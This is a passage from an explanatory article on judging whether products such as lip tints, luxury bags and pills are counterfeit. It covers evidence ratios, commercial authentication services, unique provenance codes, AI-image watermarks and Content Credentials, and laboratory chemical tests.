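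Naming the alternative can also change the result. Suppose the second proposition is that someone refilled an authentic tube. The box and tube are then authentic under both propositions, so all four answers have a ratio of 1 and the inspection can't help. Calling both the cheap copy and the refill "fake" obscures this difference.

This practice doesn't supply missing data, so where no published figures exist, examiners may rely on their professional knowledge, and they should disclose that basis so others can challenge it. Readers can also mistake the ratio for the odds that an item is fake. For the second tube, a ratio of 1,100 gives odds of about 22 to 1 at a 2% base rate of fakes. A court can ask the examiner to explain the difference, but a shopper has to estimate the base rate without help. A chatbot could reduce the problem by asking who sold the tube and for how much, then showing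 how those details change its answer.

### Companies that sell authentication

Specialised services have a large collection of items to compare, which shoppers and general-purpose chatbots lack. Entrupy, an American company, checks luxury bags and trainers for TikTok Shop and other retailers by using AI to analyse close-up images. According to CPP-Luxury, its system was using 50 million images by 2023, and the company claims an accuracy of 99.1%. LegitGrails sells a check specifically for Rhode products. Human authenticators examine customers' photographs with the help of AI and a database of authentic and counterfeit Rhode items, and the customer gets a certificate. LegitGrails claims an accuracy of more than 99.3%.

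Both figures come from the vendors, and there seems to be no independent test of either service. Even if the figures are right, two services with the same accuracy can make different kinds of errors. Suppose 87 of every 1,000 items are fake. A service that called everything authentic would be 91.3% accurate. A service that was 99.1% accurate would make nine errors. If all nine were missed fakes, it would catch only 90% of the fakes. If all nine were false alarms, it would catch every fake, but about 9% of its "fake" verdicts would be wrong.

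The 87 comes from Entrupy's report that it couldn't identify or certify 8.7% of the goods it examined in 2023, up from 8.1% the year before. Entrupy takes the rise as a sign that more fakes are reaching legitimate businesses. That may be so, but the category seems to combine likely fakes with items the system couldn't place. The percentage would also have risen if customers had sent in more unusual authentic bags or more bags they had doubts about.

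New fakes are hard to detect because a system that has learned the flaws of last year's fakes will tend to pass a copy that has corrected them. Entrupy's chief executive, Vidyuth Srinivasan, says that counterfeits keep changing and that AI needs access to information about the new ones. The company could instead train a system only on authentic goods and have it flag anything unfamiliar. That would catch some new fakes when they first appear, but it would also raise false alarms whenever a brand changed its stitching or box.

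LegitGrails promises a full refund if it makes an error, which gives it some reason to be careful. But a customer with no authentic tube to compare theirs with will seldom find out that a certificate was wrong, so a low number of refunds wouldn't show that errors are rare.

### Codes that a copy can't share

A perfect copy would pass every inspection of its appearance, but provenance, a record of where an item came from, can still expose it. The simplest form is a code that the buyer checks against the brand's database. If a whole batch shares one code, a counterfeiter only has to copy it from a box in a shop. A different code on every item is better, because if someone copies one onto 1,000 boxes, the brand will see many checks of the same code and know that copies exist. The brand still can't tell which box is authentic, and the first buyer to run the check may be holding a fake that passes.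 The buyer also has to find the brand's website independently, since a counterfeiter can print a link to a false one.

*CandyCodes* (Grover, 2022) proposes a code for pills that is much harder to copy, made by coating each pill with nonpareils, the tiny coloured sugar balls found on some chocolates. The balls land at random, so every pill gets its own pattern. As Grover explains in The Medicine Maker, the manufacturer would photograph each pill before it leaves the factory and store the pattern, and a buyer would later check a phone photograph against the database. Grover calculates that a manufacturer could make at least 10^17 such pills, or 41 million for each person on Earth, and still tell them all apart. He tested the idea on simulated patterns and on real chocolates, which a phone camera could still verify after rough handling that imitated shipping.

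Here the software only has to judge whether a pill's pattern matches a stored one, not whether the pill looks authentic. A chance match is so improbable that a match is overwhelming evidence of authenticity. But the manufacturer has to adopt the system and photograph every pill, and the system can't verify medicines made before then. A failed match could mean a fake or a badly damaged coating. An online seller could also show a picture of an authentic pill and send a different one, so the buyer has to photograph the pill that arrives.

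### Watermarks and signed records in pictures

Google adds an invisible watermark called SynthID to images, videos and audio that its AI models generate or edit. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* explains how signed-in users of the Gemini app can upload a file and ask whether AI made it. The app then looks for the watermark, which doesn't depend on spotting odd hands or shadows. This could fix one of the chatbots' worst failures. In the 1,400-picture test, they caught fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image least often, but that generator is Google's, so its pictures should carry the watermark.

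A missing watermark doesn't show whether a picture is authentic. Other companies have begun to use Google's SynthID watermark, but Gemini can currently recognise only content from Google's tools. Google acknowledges that the watermark may become undetectable after many alterations, and that small edits may not carry a detectable one. It therefore goes too far when it tells users that its AI didn't make or edit a file if the app finds no watermark.

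A missing watermark is better evidence that a picture is authentic when more fakes come from Google's models. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all fake pictures come from those models and the app detects the watermark in 95% of them. Then 52.5% of fakes and all untouched photographs have no detectable watermark. If a picture was equally likely to be fake or authentic beforehand, a missing watermark lowers the chance that it is fake from 50% to 34%. If only a tenth of fakes come from Google's models, the chance falls only to 47.5%. A forger who knows about the check can also avoid it by using another company's generator.

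Finding a watermark is strong evidence that Google's AI created or edited all or part of a picture. A photograph of a real event could carry one even if AI only brightened the sky.

Gemini can also read Content Credentials, a signed record attached to a file that can show which company's device or software made it, how people edited it and whether they used AI. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, develops the standard. A valid record is good evidence of a file's history if the signer is trustworthy. Google cautions that the credentials can't establish for certain whether a picture is AI-generated.

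An error message about the credentials can mean that someone tampered with the history, that the app that made the file had a bug, or that Gemini doesn't support the credentials because they are older than version 2.2. A missing record means even less, since many pictures never had one and a screenshot doesn't preserve it. Even a perfect record covers only the picture, so a signed, unedited photograph of a lip tint can still show a counterfeit.

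Google also advises users to look for visual flaws such as garbled text or inconsistent shadows. Users who do this are back to weighing clues, so anyone who gets a verdict from Gemini should ask whether it is based on a watermark, credentials or the picture's appearance.

### Testing what is inside

Laboratory tests examine a product's contents, so a counterfeiter can't pass them by correcting errors on the box. The chemist who worked with Wirecutter used an infrared spectrometer, which compares the chemical make-up of two samples and gives a percentage match. The supposed Nars concealer was only a 2% match for the authentic one, and two bottles of Charlotte Tilbury setting spray were 21% and 25% matches for the authentic spray. Importing or redesigned packaging could not explain differences that large.

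Scores in the middle of the range, such as the Rhode lip treatment's 80% match, were harder to interpret. Wirecutter's chemist, Rachel Johnson, wanted at least 95% before calling a product real, while a second consultant, Andrew Koenig, thought an authentic product could score as low as 80% to 90%. Only three of the 12 products met Johnson's standard, and five fell below 80%. The other four fell in the range where the experts' standards differ, even though both had the same measurements. To settle such a case, a chemist would need to know how often two authentic tubes from different batches match by only 80%. Typos are hard to judge because the equivalent rate for authentic items is missing.

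Johnson also graded each product on 14 qualities, such as shine and tackiness, and none of the 12 matched its authentic counterpart on all of them. That doesn't show they were fake, because if two authentic tubes had a 10% chance of differing on each quality, and the qualities were independent, 77% of authentic pairs would differ on at least one. The close match of the Drunk Elephant serums wasn't conclusive either, because, as Johnson pointed out, glycolic acid has such a simple structure that a copy could also match.

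Cheaper tests may make this kind of evidence more common for medicines. Bernstein describes one, a low-cost particle counter from Grover's lab. It still requires a record of how the authentic pill dissolves, and it uses up the pill being tested.

A product's maker is best placed to test it but also has an interest in the result, so L'Oréal's word didn't settle whether the orange SkinCeuticals serum was authentic. If L'Oréal was right, the journalist had saved about $60 on a real bottle that many American customers would have thrown away.
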